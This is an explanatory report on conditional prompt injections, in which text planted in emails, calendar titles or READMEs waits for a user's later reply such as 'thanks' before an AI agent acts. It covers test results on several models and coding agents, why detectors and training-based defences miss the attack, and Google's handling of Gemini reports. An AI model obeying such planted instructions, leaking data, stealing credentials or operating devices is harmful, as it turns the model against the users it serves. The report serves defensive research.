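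Wen told WIRED that malicious hackers had not exploited these vulnerabilities. Nassi and colleagues published videos of their attacks but no success rates, so their paper does not show how reliable the attacks were. However, when Szczepaniak and colleagues tested Google Assistant in August 2026, conditional injections succeeded in half of 30 trials and imperative ones in none.

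## How often conditional injections work in controlled tests

The trials on Google Assistant were a small part of a set of experiments. In August 2026, Szczepaniak and colleagues tried the same harmful requests in imperative and conditional form on seven language models, and ran a smaller comparison on nine products. On average, the models carried out 2.4% of the imperative injections and 16.5% of the conditional ones. The conditional rate ranged from 2.1% to 34.2% across models, so the average is a poor estimate for any single model.

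### Matched pairs in a simulated workplace

The researchers assembled 896 pairs of injections for the seven models. Each pair used the same harmful request in the same document, with one version written as an imperative and the other as a conditional. The pairs covered nine kinds of harm, including data theft, mass phishing, financial fraud and unwanted travel bookings, with roughly 100 pairs for each.

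The tests took place in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for measuring how well agents resist prompt injection. An agent can use the tools of a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service or an office suite with email and files. The researchers call these tools "live" because using them changes the simulated accounts, although no money or mail reaches anyone outside the simulation.

Each run had two turns. In the first, the user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of some emails, and a tool returned the document with the planted text. In the second, the user sent a harmless message that contained the trigger. The imperative runs included the same second message, so both versions had two chances to succeed.

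For each kind of harm, the researchers listed the tools that would cause it. The list for financial fraud, for example, contains the tools that send money, schedule a payment or change a scheduled one. A run counted as a success only if, in either turn, the model called a listed tool with validly formatted arguments and the software executed the call.

This measure seems to check which tool the model called, but not whether the money went to the attacker, so it could count a call made for an innocent reason. Such calls are unlikely to explain the results in general, because the same second message never led to a harmful call in the imperative runs.

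The researchers also recorded whether anything in the simulated accounts had changed. On five of the seven models, such changes were less common than successes. The researchers had expected the opposite, since harmless tool calls also cause changes. On Grok-4.20, 30.4% of conditional runs changed something, but 34.2% counted as successes. Some of the successful calls seem to have had no effect, perhaps because the tool returned an error. The differences are only a few percentage points and do not alter the main result.

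### Results by model

Four of the models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers ran these in a compressed form and reached the other three through their developers' services. They used a version of Grok-4.20 that does not reason at length before it answers. The system prompt was a single sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant, so the tests left out any warnings about untrusted text that a product might add.

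| Model | Imperative | Conditional | 95% interval for conditional | Conditional, acted in turn 1 | Conditional, acted in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 31.1–37.3% | 0.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 23.3–29.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 17.0–22.1% | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
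| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 11.0–15.4% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.4–3.3% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.4–3.3% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Mean | 2.4% | 16.5% | | | |

The two columns for turns can add up to more than the conditional rate because a model sometimes acted in both turns. The conditional version succeeded more often on every model, by a statistically significant margin. For the Qwen models, however, the 2.1% rate is about 19 of the 896 pairs.

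The imperative injections never succeeded in the second turn on any model. If a model ignored an order when it first read it, a later "thanks" did not make it carry the order out. A second user message alone therefore does not explain why the conditional versions did better. On Grok-4.20, about 99% of the conditional successes came from runs in which the model did nothing harmful until the trigger arrived. The figure was 45% on Llama-3.1-8B, which often carried out planted orders immediately, with or without a condition.

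This control does not separate the effect of wording from the effect of timing. Every conditional injection differed from its partner in both, and the study had no version whose condition the user's first request already met. Models may be more willing to follow any instruction with an "if" in it, whether or not they have to wait. The distinction matters to defenders because a detector that examines wording addresses the first effect, while a limit on later tool calls addresses the second.

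A second experiment in the same paper found a much smaller advantage for conditional wording. As a baseline for testing defences, the researchers ran 2,002 pairs on an unprotected Llama-3.3-70B. The imperative injections succeeded in 18.7% of runs and the conditional ones in 27.5%, and the model acted on 12.0% of the conditional ones in the first turn. In the first experiment, the imperative rate on the closely related Llama-3.1-70B was 0.1%. The two experiments used different sets of pairs and may have differed in other settings, so the newer model is not necessarily less resistant. But a near-zero imperative rate evidently depends on the details of the test.

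### Triggers and goals

The researchers also broke down the conditional results by the three types of trigger they tried.

| Trigger | Grok-4.20 | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini-2.5-flash | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closings | 59.6% | 40.4% | 31.1% | 24.9% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Task words | 19.3% | 20.6% | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
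| Meta references | 2.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Closings worked best on every model except Qwen2.5-72B, where all the rates were very low. The overall rates in the first table combine the three types, and the published percentages imply that closings made up a little over two-fifths of the pairs. If an attacker used only closings, the mean rate across the seven models would be 26.7% instead of 16.5%.

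The comparison between triggers is weaker than the one between imperative and conditional wording, because the researchers did not match pairs across trigger types. Some of the difference between triggers could come from the harmful actions that happened to be used with each type.

Results varied widely with the action the injection requested. Neither Llama model made the unwanted travel bookings, but Grok-4.20 did so in 64% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 41%. Llama-3.1-8B carried out credential theft in 83% of runs, compared with 34% for Grok-4.20 and 2% for GPT-4.1. The two Qwen models had nearly all their failures on one goal, letting an outsider into a Slack workspace or channel.

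Each kind of harm was also tested in only one simulated setting, with the injection planted in only one place. The booking instructions were always in hotel reviews, and the credential thefts always began with a web page. If a model followed one kind of injection more often than another, the reason could therefore be either the requested action or the source of the text.

### Trials on nine products

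In a separate set of trials, Szczepaniak and colleagues tested eight coding agents and Google Assistant, and they describe one procedure for all nine. They put the injection in the README file of a GitHub repository, the page that normally explains a software project, and asked the agent to download and read the repository's files. Then they sent a friendly follow-up containing the trigger. A trial succeeded if data the researchers had planted reached a server they controlled, which is a stricter test than the tool call in AgentDojo.

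Each product went through 30 conditional and 30 imperative trials.

| Product | Model | Imperative | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3% | 83% |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code-1-Flash, low setting | 0% | 70% |
| Devin CLI | SWE 1.6 Slow | 0% | 57% |
| Amazon Kiro CLI | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 57% |
| Cursor CLI | Composer 2.5 Fast | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 53% |
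| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Google Assistant | Not given | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI Codex | 5.4-mini, low reasoning | 0% | 43% |

The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. The researchers give a 95% interval of 27 to 61% for Codex's 43%, and the same method gives 66 to 93% for Gemini CLI's 83%. The table doesn't support a ranking of the products with rates between those two. An observed rate of 0% for imperative injections is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, but the gap between conditional and imperative injections is much too large to be due to chance.

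Most of these models were small or fast versions, or ran with little reasoning, so the results may not apply to the same products with a stronger model. The coding agents' rates were also higher than almost all of those in AgentDojo, perhaps partly because of the README file. READMEs often contain instructions that a developer wants an agent to follow, such as how to install the software, so an agent has more reason to trust a README than a hotel review. The researchers do not mention whether they left the products' confirmation prompts on, or who answered them. That matters for an agent like Claude Code, which normally asks before it runs a terminal command.

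The researchers describe the comparison text in these trials as a naive imperative injection and accept that a better one could narrow the gap. Rashidi (2026) tested the effect of wording in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, giving GPT-4o-mini four versions of the same immediate orders. The plain version succeeded in 5 of 20 runs, one that appealed to authority in 12, and one that assigned the model a new role in 15. With so few runs, none of the differences from the authority version was statistically significant, but they are large enough to make a single weak baseline a concern.

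The entry for Google Assistant does not fit the described procedure, which tests whether an agent sends planted data from a repository to a server. Its listed outcomes are controlling home devices, locating the user, deleting calendar events and streaming video, which closely resemble the earlier calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues. The 30 trials may have used calendar invitations and a different test of success, and may have covered several of these actions. Without that information, readers can't compare the 50% rate with the rates for the coding agents or assign it to any one action, such as switching on a boiler.

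### Whether well-defended models are more exposed

Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude from the paired study that the models which most reliably refuse imperative injections, Grok-4.20 and Llama-3.1-70B, are the most susceptible to conditional ones. They argue that these more capable, safer models follow instructions selectively, and that a delayed condition gets past this selectivity.

The paper's table does not support its general claim. Five models obeyed at most 0.1% of the imperative injections, but their rates for conditional injections were 34.2%, 26.1%, 13.1%, 2.1% and 2.1%, which include the highest and lowest in the study. The two Qwen models refused imperative injections as reliably as Grok-4.20 did, and also refused nearly all the conditional ones. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen2.5-72B is slightly larger than Llama-3.1-70B.

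The data support the narrower conclusion that a model's resistance to imperative injections is a poor predictor of its resistance to conditional ones. This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that models resist mainly the attacks they recognise from training.

The result for Qwen2.5 does not guarantee that other Qwen models are safe. Kiro and Qwen Code both used a newer Qwen model designed for programming, and both leaked data in more than half of the conditional trials. The setting was also different, so it is hard to know whether the model or the setting mattered.

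### From a test rate to a conversation

In every one of these tests the user was certain to say the trigger. A real user might not, and the measured rate then has to be multiplied by the chance that they do. For a conversation in which the assistant has already read the planted text, the calculation is:

*chance of success = a + q × b*

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model acts as soon as it reads the text, *b* is the share in which it acts only after the trigger, and *q* is the chance that the user gives the trigger.

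For GPT-4.1, the measured success rate with closings such as "thanks" was 24.6%, and *a* is close to zero because the model almost never acted early. If users say the chosen word in 30% of conversations, the chance of success is 0.30 × 24.6%, or about 7.4%. It falls to 2.5% if they say it in only 10% of conversations and rises to 14.8% if they say it in 60%. The 30% is an assumption, as the study did not measure how often people thank an assistant. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the user asks about the planted item at all.

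An imperative injection doesn't depend on a reply, so the same formula shows when an attacker gains by waiting for one. On GPT-4.1 and Grok-4.20, where the imperative versions never worked, the conditional version does better if there is any chance that the user will give the trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, it does better only if the user gives the trigger in nearly 40% of conversations. In the second experiment, with Llama-3.3-70B, the threshold is about 43%. Users of the two Llama models might say "thanks" less often than that, in which case an imperative injection would work better.

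A broader condition would raise *q*. Some of the Gemini demonstrations used a condition that almost any reply would meet, but the paired study did not measure how well models respond to such conditions.

### Replications and newer models

No other group appears to have repeated the paired comparison. Ben Nassi co-wrote both this study and the earlier paper on Gemini invitations, so the two main sources of evidence are not fully independent. The researchers offer their pairs and test software to other researchers on request for defensive work, so replication is possible but slower to arrange than with open data.

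*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), from a team largely at Microsoft, reports the nearest independent test. The team tried 40 imperative attacks from AgentDojo's office setting on GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model than any in the paired study, and none succeeded. They then had another model rewrite each attack, and 7 of the 40 new versions (17.5%) succeeded. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%.

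The result is similar in size to the 16.5% average in the paired study, but the rewriting changed three things at once. The new attacks had a condition, concerned the same subject as the user's request, and altered an action the user wanted instead of adding another. For example, such an attack might get an assistant to report the wrong total from an invoice. Any of these changes could have made the attacks more effective. The team's definition also includes conditions that the user's original request already meets, so the test didn't require the model to wait for a reply.

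In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4, another newer model, never carried out an instruction left in the conversation. None of these studies compared matched imperative and conditional injections on the most capable models available in the autumn of 2026, and Szczepaniak and colleagues note that they did not test larger commercial models.

This shortage exists partly because standard tests rarely contain conditional attacks. Chang and colleagues examined nine collections of prompt injections and found that most of the attacks were unconditional. Conditional ones appeared mainly in collections designed to study them. They note that an existing attack is easy to disguise with an encoding, but adding a condition usually means changing how the test works. A system can therefore score very well on thousands of attacks without being tested on any that wait for a user's later reply.

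### Longer delays

The paired study always placed the trigger in the message right after the planted text. No published experiment appears to have measured how the success rate of a conditional instruction changes after three, ten or twenty more turns in the same conversation. Li and colleagues' extended sessions come closest, but they used false facts instead of conditional instructions.

Rashidi's main experiment tested how the success of an injection varies with the position of the poisoned tool within a single request, which is what "depth" in the title refers to. On GPT-4o-mini, orders to act immediately succeeded in 60% of runs when they were in the first tool's output, 20% in the second's, 10% in the third's and none in the fourth's or fifth's. The rate fell mostly because the agent finished its task before it reached the poisoned tool. At the second position, for example, it never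 saw the planted text in 13 of 20 runs. The experiment shows that an attacker needs to choose a source the agent will read, but it doesn't measure how long a model remembers a condition.

In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that unfold over long tasks in Claude Code and Codex, and confirmed successful attacks in eight kinds of workflow. These attacks spread through connected stages of the agent's own work instead of waiting for the user to say something.

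Researchers have also tested longer gaps, where the agent saves the instruction to memory. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* reports that saved rules led to a leak in a new session in 70.0 to 92.5% of trials on Claude Code and 30.8 to 75.8% on OpenClaw, depending on the model. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the Claude Code figures were not measured on Anthropic's models.

Those percentages leave out the first step, saving the rule, which the agents did in only 61.7 to 77.5% of attempts. Some of the later success rates are higher than this, so they cannot measure the whole attack across the same attempts. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash saved the rule 69.7% of the time, and the rate for acting on it later was 92.5%. If the two steps are independent, the whole attack would succeed about 64% of the time. The study did not test matching imperative injections without the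 condition, so it does not show whether the condition helped.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about the user, which could influence later answers and tool use when relevant. But Chang and colleagues classify these injections as unconditional because the planted text contains no trigger.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests an attack in which an email plants an instruction that the agent saves to memory. The instruction takes effect in a later session, when the user brings up a sensitive subject such as health, tax or legal trouble, and the agent then sends the user's information to the attacker. According to *PerMIT* (2026), the testers can insert a chosen number of unrelated sessions between the email and the trigger. A similar test within one conversation, with harmless turns in place of sessions, could measure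 how long a conditional instruction lasts when the agent hasn't saved it to memory.

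## Why checks confined to one turn miss the attack

In the lamp example, the planted title enters the context in the first turn. The lamp comes on in the second, when the only new text is the user's "thanks". Anyone who examined each turn separately would see a strange title that had no effect, and later an action that seems to follow from the user's own message.

Li and colleagues express this formally. In slightly simplified form, an agent's next action depends on four things:

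*next action = f(earlier conversation, user's new message, saved state, tool results from this turn)*

An imperative injection works through the current turn's tool results. The text of a delayed injection is already in the earlier conversation or the saved state when it takes effect, so the current tool results may be harmless. Li and colleagues warn that defences which inspect only what each request retrieves may therefore miss the attack, and that the harm is difficult to trace afterwards. For example, if a user's thank-you triggers an injected instruction to turn on a lamp, the record of that turn contains the thank-you and the tool call but not the instruction.

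### Rules that depend on the latest message

The same-turn restriction blocks the lamp tool while the assistant is waiting for the planted condition to be met, but lapses when the user says thanks, which is when the assistant would call the tool. Rehberger pointed out this weakness on Embrace The Red when he first described the rule.

A restriction that lasted as long as the untrusted text stayed in the context would also cover later turns. But after reading one email, an assistant might be unable to switch on a light for the rest of the chat. Defences that track untrusted text across turns try to reduce this loss of function.

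Another possible safeguard is to check that the user asked for the action. The simplest version of this check requires a new user message before a sensitive tool call. A reply of "thanks" would pass, even though it shows only that the user is still there.

A stricter check could compare the action with what the user's message means, perhaps using a second model. If that model reads only "thanks", it should block the lamp action. But it would also block the lights from going off for a user who says "goodnight" after asking earlier for that word to turn them off. To allow that, the model needs to read the earlier conversation, which in the attack contains a sentence linking "thanks" to the lamp. It then has to work out whether the user or a stranger set the condition, which the assistant got wrong.

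This is an inference from how such checks would work, since Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test one. They argue that conditional injections violate the assumptions of defences that look for tool calls outside the agent's plan, because the attacker's call is of the same type as the one the user has just requested. Their argument applies to a task trigger, such as a request to send an email that also causes a second email to go to the attacker, but not to "thanks", which requests no tool. A plan based on that message alone would not include the lamp.

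### What a "yes" approves

An attacker gains little by waiting for the user to say "thanks" if the software then asks whether to switch on the hall lamp. The protection fails when the software treats an ordinary chat reply as confirmation and skips that question. A proper confirmation comes after the model has written a tool call. In Rehberger's memory demonstration, the user said "yes" before the model wrote the call that saved the false memories, so the user could not have approved that call.

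Who writes the question also matters. If the model writes it, a planted sentence can influence the wording, and a "yes" to a question like "Shall I finish up?" could be taken as approval for almost anything. Software can instead build the question from the tool call, including the device, the recipient or the text the assistant is about to save. A "yes" to that question is much better evidence of consent, although people can still agree without reading. Neither the Gemini demonstrations nor the paired study measured how often users would approve a planted action that the software had described accurately.

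### Classifiers that scan retrieved text

A content classifier scores text for signs of prompt injection, and the software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. The calendar's output in the first turn contains both the condition and the action, so if the classifier scans that output and misses the injection in the title, the delay did not cause the miss.

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three detectors as their developers released them. PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classify the text directly. PIShield runs the text through a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and applies a small classifier to the activations from one layer.

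The test set contained 1,870 documents with a conditional injection and 3,998 harmless ones. The researchers placed each injection in the middle of an ordinary text, such as an email or a Wikipedia article. They set every detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless documents. At that rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the conditional injections, PIGuard 40.5% and PIShield 13.4%.

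How many injections a detector catches depends heavily on its threshold. Prompt Guard 2 scored the malicious document higher in about 95% of comparisons with a harmless one, but at its default threshold it flagged only 16.5% of the conditional injections. Lowering the threshold until it caught all of them would also have flagged 46% of the harmless documents. For PIGuard and PIShield, catching every injection would have meant flagging 92% and 97% of the harmless documents, respectively.

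The researchers think the detectors missed the attacks because they had learned to recognise blunt commands and had never seen conditional ones. The paper's appendix suggests this is not the whole explanation, because it does not show the detectors doing better on imperative injections. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 47.1% of the conditional injections and 24.0% of the imperative ones. PIShield flagged 77.9% of each, along with nearly half of the harmless documents. The published totals for Prompt Guard 2 imply that it flagged at most about 12% of the imperative injections, also below its rate for conditional ones.

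The paper's claim that conditional wording gets past every layer of defence at least as often as imperative wording does not hold for these classifiers on static documents, although they were poor at recognising both. One likely reason for the poor recognition is that the planted text was typically about 20 words in a document of about 120. The researchers note that the surrounding text can dilute the signal when a classifier scores a whole document at once.

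### Why the ranking changed on agent traffic

Szczepaniak and colleagues also applied the detectors to tool results from AgentDojo. They first ran a Llama-3.3-70B agent without any defence, then ran the detectors on the tool results in its logs. They counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged any tool result in that run. They chose new thresholds for this material, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate.

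| Detector | Injections caught in static documents | Malicious tool results caught | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 17.6% | 22.7% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 1.2% | 31.7% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 56.6% | 9.7% |

PIShield went from last place to first. The researchers point to the change in input, from short documents that often resembled chat instructions to longer tool results in a structured data format. PIShield seems to detect instructions of any kind, whether or not somebody planted them, which may explain why the change mattered so much. Half of the collections that supplied the harmless static documents consisted of chats and instructions written for training language models. PIShield flagged 97.6% of the harmless documents from one of these, Alpaca, and none from Wikipedia.

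PIShield therefore needed a very high threshold to keep false alarms on the static documents to 1%, and most attacks scored below it. A list of transactions or calendar entries normally contains few instructions, so a planted one stands out and a lower threshold can keep false alarms just as rare. If this explanation is right, PIShield would do worse for an assistant that reads software documentation or emails full of requests. The researchers did not test that directly, and they do not specifically explain why PIGuard failed almost completely on tool results.

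The share of attacks a detector stops can also differ from the share of malicious tool results it catches. Prompt Guard 2 caught 17.6% of those results but cut successful attacks by about a third. Many planted texts would have failed anyway, so a detection helps only in runs where the model would have obeyed. Because the researchers worked from logs, they could calculate which attacks a detector would have blocked, but not how many of the user's ordinary tasks it would have disrupted.

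Some of the paper's summary figures appear to conflict. According to one, unmodified detectors catch at most 52.7% of conditional injections, and according to another, they catch at most 18.8% of malicious tool results, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The 52.7% is Prompt Guard 2's result on static documents. The 18.8% matches none of the detailed results, and PIShield's 56.6% detection rate on tool results contradicts it.

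The paper also gives two main success rates for the undefended agent. The rate is 27.5% across all 2,002 conditional injections, and 34.3% across the 1,556 left after the researchers excluded runs in which the model reached its length limit and returned an empty answer. Excluding those runs raises the rate because an empty answer cannot contain a tool call. A fair comparison has to use the rate that matches the defence's set of runs.

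### Training a model to ignore retrieved instructions

Developers can also train the assistant's model to treat retrieved text as information only. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a method of this kind, which starts from a collection of instructions paired with the data they apply to. For each pair, the developers take a second instruction from the collection and insert it into the data as an injection. An unmodified copy of the model then writes two responses:

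- the preferred response, which answers the original instruction using the clean data;
- the rejected response, which answers the injected instruction.

Training makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so over many examples the model learns to follow the user's instruction and ignore the one in the data. But each example ends after a single response. In the lamp example, the assistant's first answer would already look like the preferred response, because it lists the week's events and leaves the lamp alone. The training examples include no later user message from which the model could learn to keep ignoring the planted text.

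Szczepaniak and colleagues tested the released Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is built on Llama-3.3-70B, using 2,002 matched pairs.

| Model | Imperative | Conditional, acted in turn 1 | Conditional, acted in turn 2 | Conditional, acted in either turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

The training stopped every imperative injection and every attempt to act on a conditional one during the first turn. But the model still carried out 11.8% of the conditional injections, all of them after the trigger. In the second turn, the training reduced the injections' success rate by less than a third.

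Meta-SecAlign's 11.8% attack success rate includes runs with empty answers, so the matching baseline is 27.5%. Against that baseline, Meta-SecAlign removed about 57% of the successful conditional attacks. PIShield removed about 72% on its own set of runs, Prompt Guard 2 removed 34%, and PIGuard removed 8%. Comparing Meta-SecAlign's 11.8% with the 34.3% baseline used for the detectors would overstate its effect.

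According to the researchers, the remaining attacks succeed because the planted instruction is no longer in the untrusted data by the second turn. They say it is now in the conversation history, which the model trusts, and the newest message comes from the user. Their account of where the instruction is would be true if the assistant had copied the condition into its own reply, as Gemini did in Rehberger's tests. Otherwise the instruction is still in the tool result where it arrived, and nothing in the procedure they describe changes its label between the turns.

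A more cautious explanation is that the model learned to ignore injected instructions when the data came immediately before its answer, but did so less reliably after another exchange. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of copying because the researchers don't report how often the model repeated the condition. Further training on two-turn examples helped only slightly, so the lack of them in earlier training may not be the whole problem.

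### Tests of what the text makes the model do now

Two recent defences judge retrieved text by its effect on the model. This should make them less dependent on specific wording than a text classifier, but a conditional injection is designed to have no effect on tool calls at first. Their developers tested them only against injections meant to work within the current task, so their performance on the lamp example has to be inferred from their designs.

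Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools often return more than an agent needs. In their ParseData module, a language model first specifies which data the agent expects, in what format and within what limits, and then extracts only those data from the tool result. If the user asks when the next meeting starts, the module passes on the time but not a long sentence in the meeting's title.

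This filtering does not depend on when an instruction takes effect, so it could remove a conditional injection as easily as an imperative one. But when the user asks what is on this week, the agent needs the titles, and a title has no fixed format. ParseData instructs the extracting model to ignore any instructions it finds, and that model might shorten or drop a title that contains an injection, but it might equally return the whole title as the requested data.

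A second module, CheckTool, handles longer text that the agent needs in full, such as an email to summarise. It shows the text to a language model and checks whether the model calls a tool. If the model does, the software can reject the text or have the model remove the words that caused the call. Otherwise, the software treats the text as safe.

A model that follows the planted condition would make no call during this test, because nobody has said thanks. CheckTool would then approve the title and pass it to the assistant. CheckTool could still catch models that act too early. In the undefended test of Llama-3.3-70B, early action accounted for 12.0 of the 27.5 percentage points of conditional success. This suggests that CheckTool might miss more than half of successful attacks, though the estimate is rough because the set-ups differ. Developers could add likely replies such as "thanks" to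 the test, but an attacker could choose a trigger they had not tried.

The two modules together were very effective against the immediate attacks that Yu and colleagues tested. With the strongest of the three attacks, the success rate on gpt-oss-120b fell from 26.5% to 0.5% or less. The modules also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 62% to between 44 and 48%, depending on their order. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss an injection that supplies a false email address for a payment the user wants to make, because the injection triggers no unauthorised tool call. An injection with a dormant condition would exploit the same gap.

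The other defence is IntentGuard, from *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). It makes the model list, as part of its reasoning, the instructions it intends to follow, then compares each one with the text in the context. If an instruction matches part of a tool result or other untrusted text, the software either asks the user for confirmation or masks that part and runs the model again.

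In the first turn of the lamp example, the model should list the user's question about the week. It is unclear whether the model would also list the condition. Intending to switch on the lamp after a thank-you arguably counts as intending to follow an instruction, but the text that begins the model's list describes the entries as "completed or ongoing tasks", so the model could easily leave out a task that has not started.

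IntentGuard could still catch the attack in the second turn if the software runs it again. By then the model is about to call the lamp tool, so switching on the lamp is an ongoing task and belongs on the list. The software searches the whole input for the source of each instruction. If the calendar's output is still there and labelled as untrusted, the planted title should match, even though it arrived a turn earlier. On this reasoning, IntentGuard is more likely than CheckTool to catch the attack.

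It could still fail if the model described its task as responding to the user's thanks, which would match the user's message and look legitimate. It could also fail if a long conversation had lost the original calendar output but kept the assistant's summary, with a copy of the condition. In their simplest arrangement, Kang and colleagues label system and user text as trusted and tool results as untrusted, but they do not specify how to label the assistant's earlier replies, such as that summary.

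The list can also miss instructions that the model carries out. In a test of Qwen3-32B under an attack designed to keep the planted instruction off the list, the model carried out 10.9% of all the instructions examined without having listed them, which was more than a third of those it carried out. IntentGuard nevertheless reduced the attack's success rate from 72.3% to 9.2% in AgentDojo and raised no false alarms on harmless tasks. A two-turn test would show whether the model still lists an instruction once the user's own message has triggered it.

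## How Google and other vendors responded

Google knew about delayed tool invocation for more than a year before it made broad changes to Gemini. Rehberger tested the technique in November 2023. He writes on Embrace The Red that he reported it over 12 months before he reported the memory attack in December 2024, so he first reported it in the last weeks of 2023.

| Report to Google | Finding | Google's response |
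|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | A planted instruction could open a private document in a later turn | No specific step against the delay |
| December 2024 | The same technique could save false memories | Rated the risk low in both likelihood and impact |
| 22 February 2025 | Invitations and emails could set off home devices, apps and data leaks | Wider confirmations, stricter link handling and content classifiers |
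| 17 August 2025 | A further weakness in how Gemini matched approval to an action | An improved content classifier, confirmed on 14 November 2025 |

### From the first report to the calendar attacks

According to Techzine, a technology news site, Google's first response, after earlier data-theft attacks, was to restrict the links Gemini could display. Google took no further step against delayed tool invocation because nobody then knew of another way to get the data out.

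Stopping there is defensible if data theft is the only concern. Rehberger's first test had only shown a private document to its owner. But the delayed tool call still worked, and by early 2025 Gemini could also save memories and operate home devices. Both can do harm without sending anything to an attacker.

Google classified the memory attack as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact. It wrote in the ticket that the product team might still decide to fix the problem, and Rehberger promised to update his post if they did.

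Google responded more strongly to the calendar attacks. Nassi and colleagues sent it a report and videos on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. They also asked several Google employees to escalate the matter. Google requested 90 days to prepare its defences and met the researchers online on 6 March. The 90 days would have ended on 23 May. On 26 June, Google asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper.

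In the full statement, Google says it assigned teams from the Gemini app, Workspace, Trust & Safety and AI Safety to the problem and accelerated some defences it was already developing. Gemini would now require explicit approval for risky operations involving Workspace data, device control or interactions between applications. Google also improved the detection of unsafe links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It reran the researchers' prompts with many variations and says this confirmed that the defences were robust, but the statement includes no success rates.

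Of these changes, the approval requirement matters most for a delayed attack, because it should not lapse when the user sends another message.

### The layers Google described in June 2025

On 13 June, about two weeks before that statement, Google published a general account of how it defends Gemini against indirect prompt injection. The first defence is the model's training. Google DeepMind (2025) said in May that an automated system constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. According to the June post, training on adversarial data made the Gemini 2.5 models significantly more resistant. Google also described five layers of defence around the model.

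Content classifiers check the emails and files that Gemini retrieves for malicious instructions. Google built them using a catalogue of attacks and vulnerabilities, compiled with help from outside researchers, and was still rolling them out in June. Gemini leaves out any items that contain malicious instructions and answers from the rest, or blocks its response if every item contains them.

A second layer, which Google calls security thought reinforcement, surrounds the retrieved content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any other instructions. Google's diagram also shows an extra reasoning step, which can block a response that passed the classifiers.

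As another layer of defense, Gemini does not load images from outside addresses, which closes the leak that worried Rehberger in 2023. It also checks links using Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious links with a removal notice.

The fourth layer is the confirmation step, such as Gemini asking before it deletes a day's events. The last is a notice that appears when another defence has stopped something, with a link to a help page about the attack.

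Google's post does not discuss instructions that wait for a later message, so how its defenses affect a delayed attack has to be inferred from their design. The classifiers are most likely to catch the attack when Gemini first reads the text. Google does not explain whether the reminders stay in place after the user's next message. The link checks and the confirmation step apply to what Gemini is about to show or do, so they could stop a delayed attack in any turn. However, Google promises confirmation only for "certain actions", which the post does not list. The notice appears only after another layer has acted, so it adds no protection against a planted condition that the other layers have missed.

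Nassi and colleagues say that each of these layers was either ineffective or not yet deployed at the time of their study, but they don't say which. The calendar demonstrations therefore can't be treated as a test of these defences.

### The dispute over severity

Rehberger accepts some of the reasons for a low rating. He calls the memory attack "a bit of a social engineering/phishing attack" because the attacker has to persuade the user to continue the conversation, although he thinks that is probably not difficult. But he disagrees about the impact, because even if such attacks are rare, false information in memory could affect a victim's later conversations and decisions.

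Some press coverage, like the OECD's incident entry, made stronger claims than he did. Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, which quotes a report from Ars Technica, describes the false memories as permanent.

Nassi and colleagues wanted to challenge what they saw as an industry habit of treating attacks on AI products as low risk. They hoped their paper would have the effect that the 2015 remote hack of a Jeep Cherokee had on car security. They adapted their scoring method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for vehicles.

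The method gives each threat an impact and a likelihood. Impact is the highest of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. A leak of someone's emails therefore counts as critical on privacy grounds, even if it costs the victim nothing. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. As the paper describes them, nearly all the Gemini attacks need:

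- ordinary equipment (3)
- a computing graduate's skills (2)
- no particular moment to strike (3)
- the victim's email address (2)
- less than a day's preparation (3)
- a common action by the user (2)

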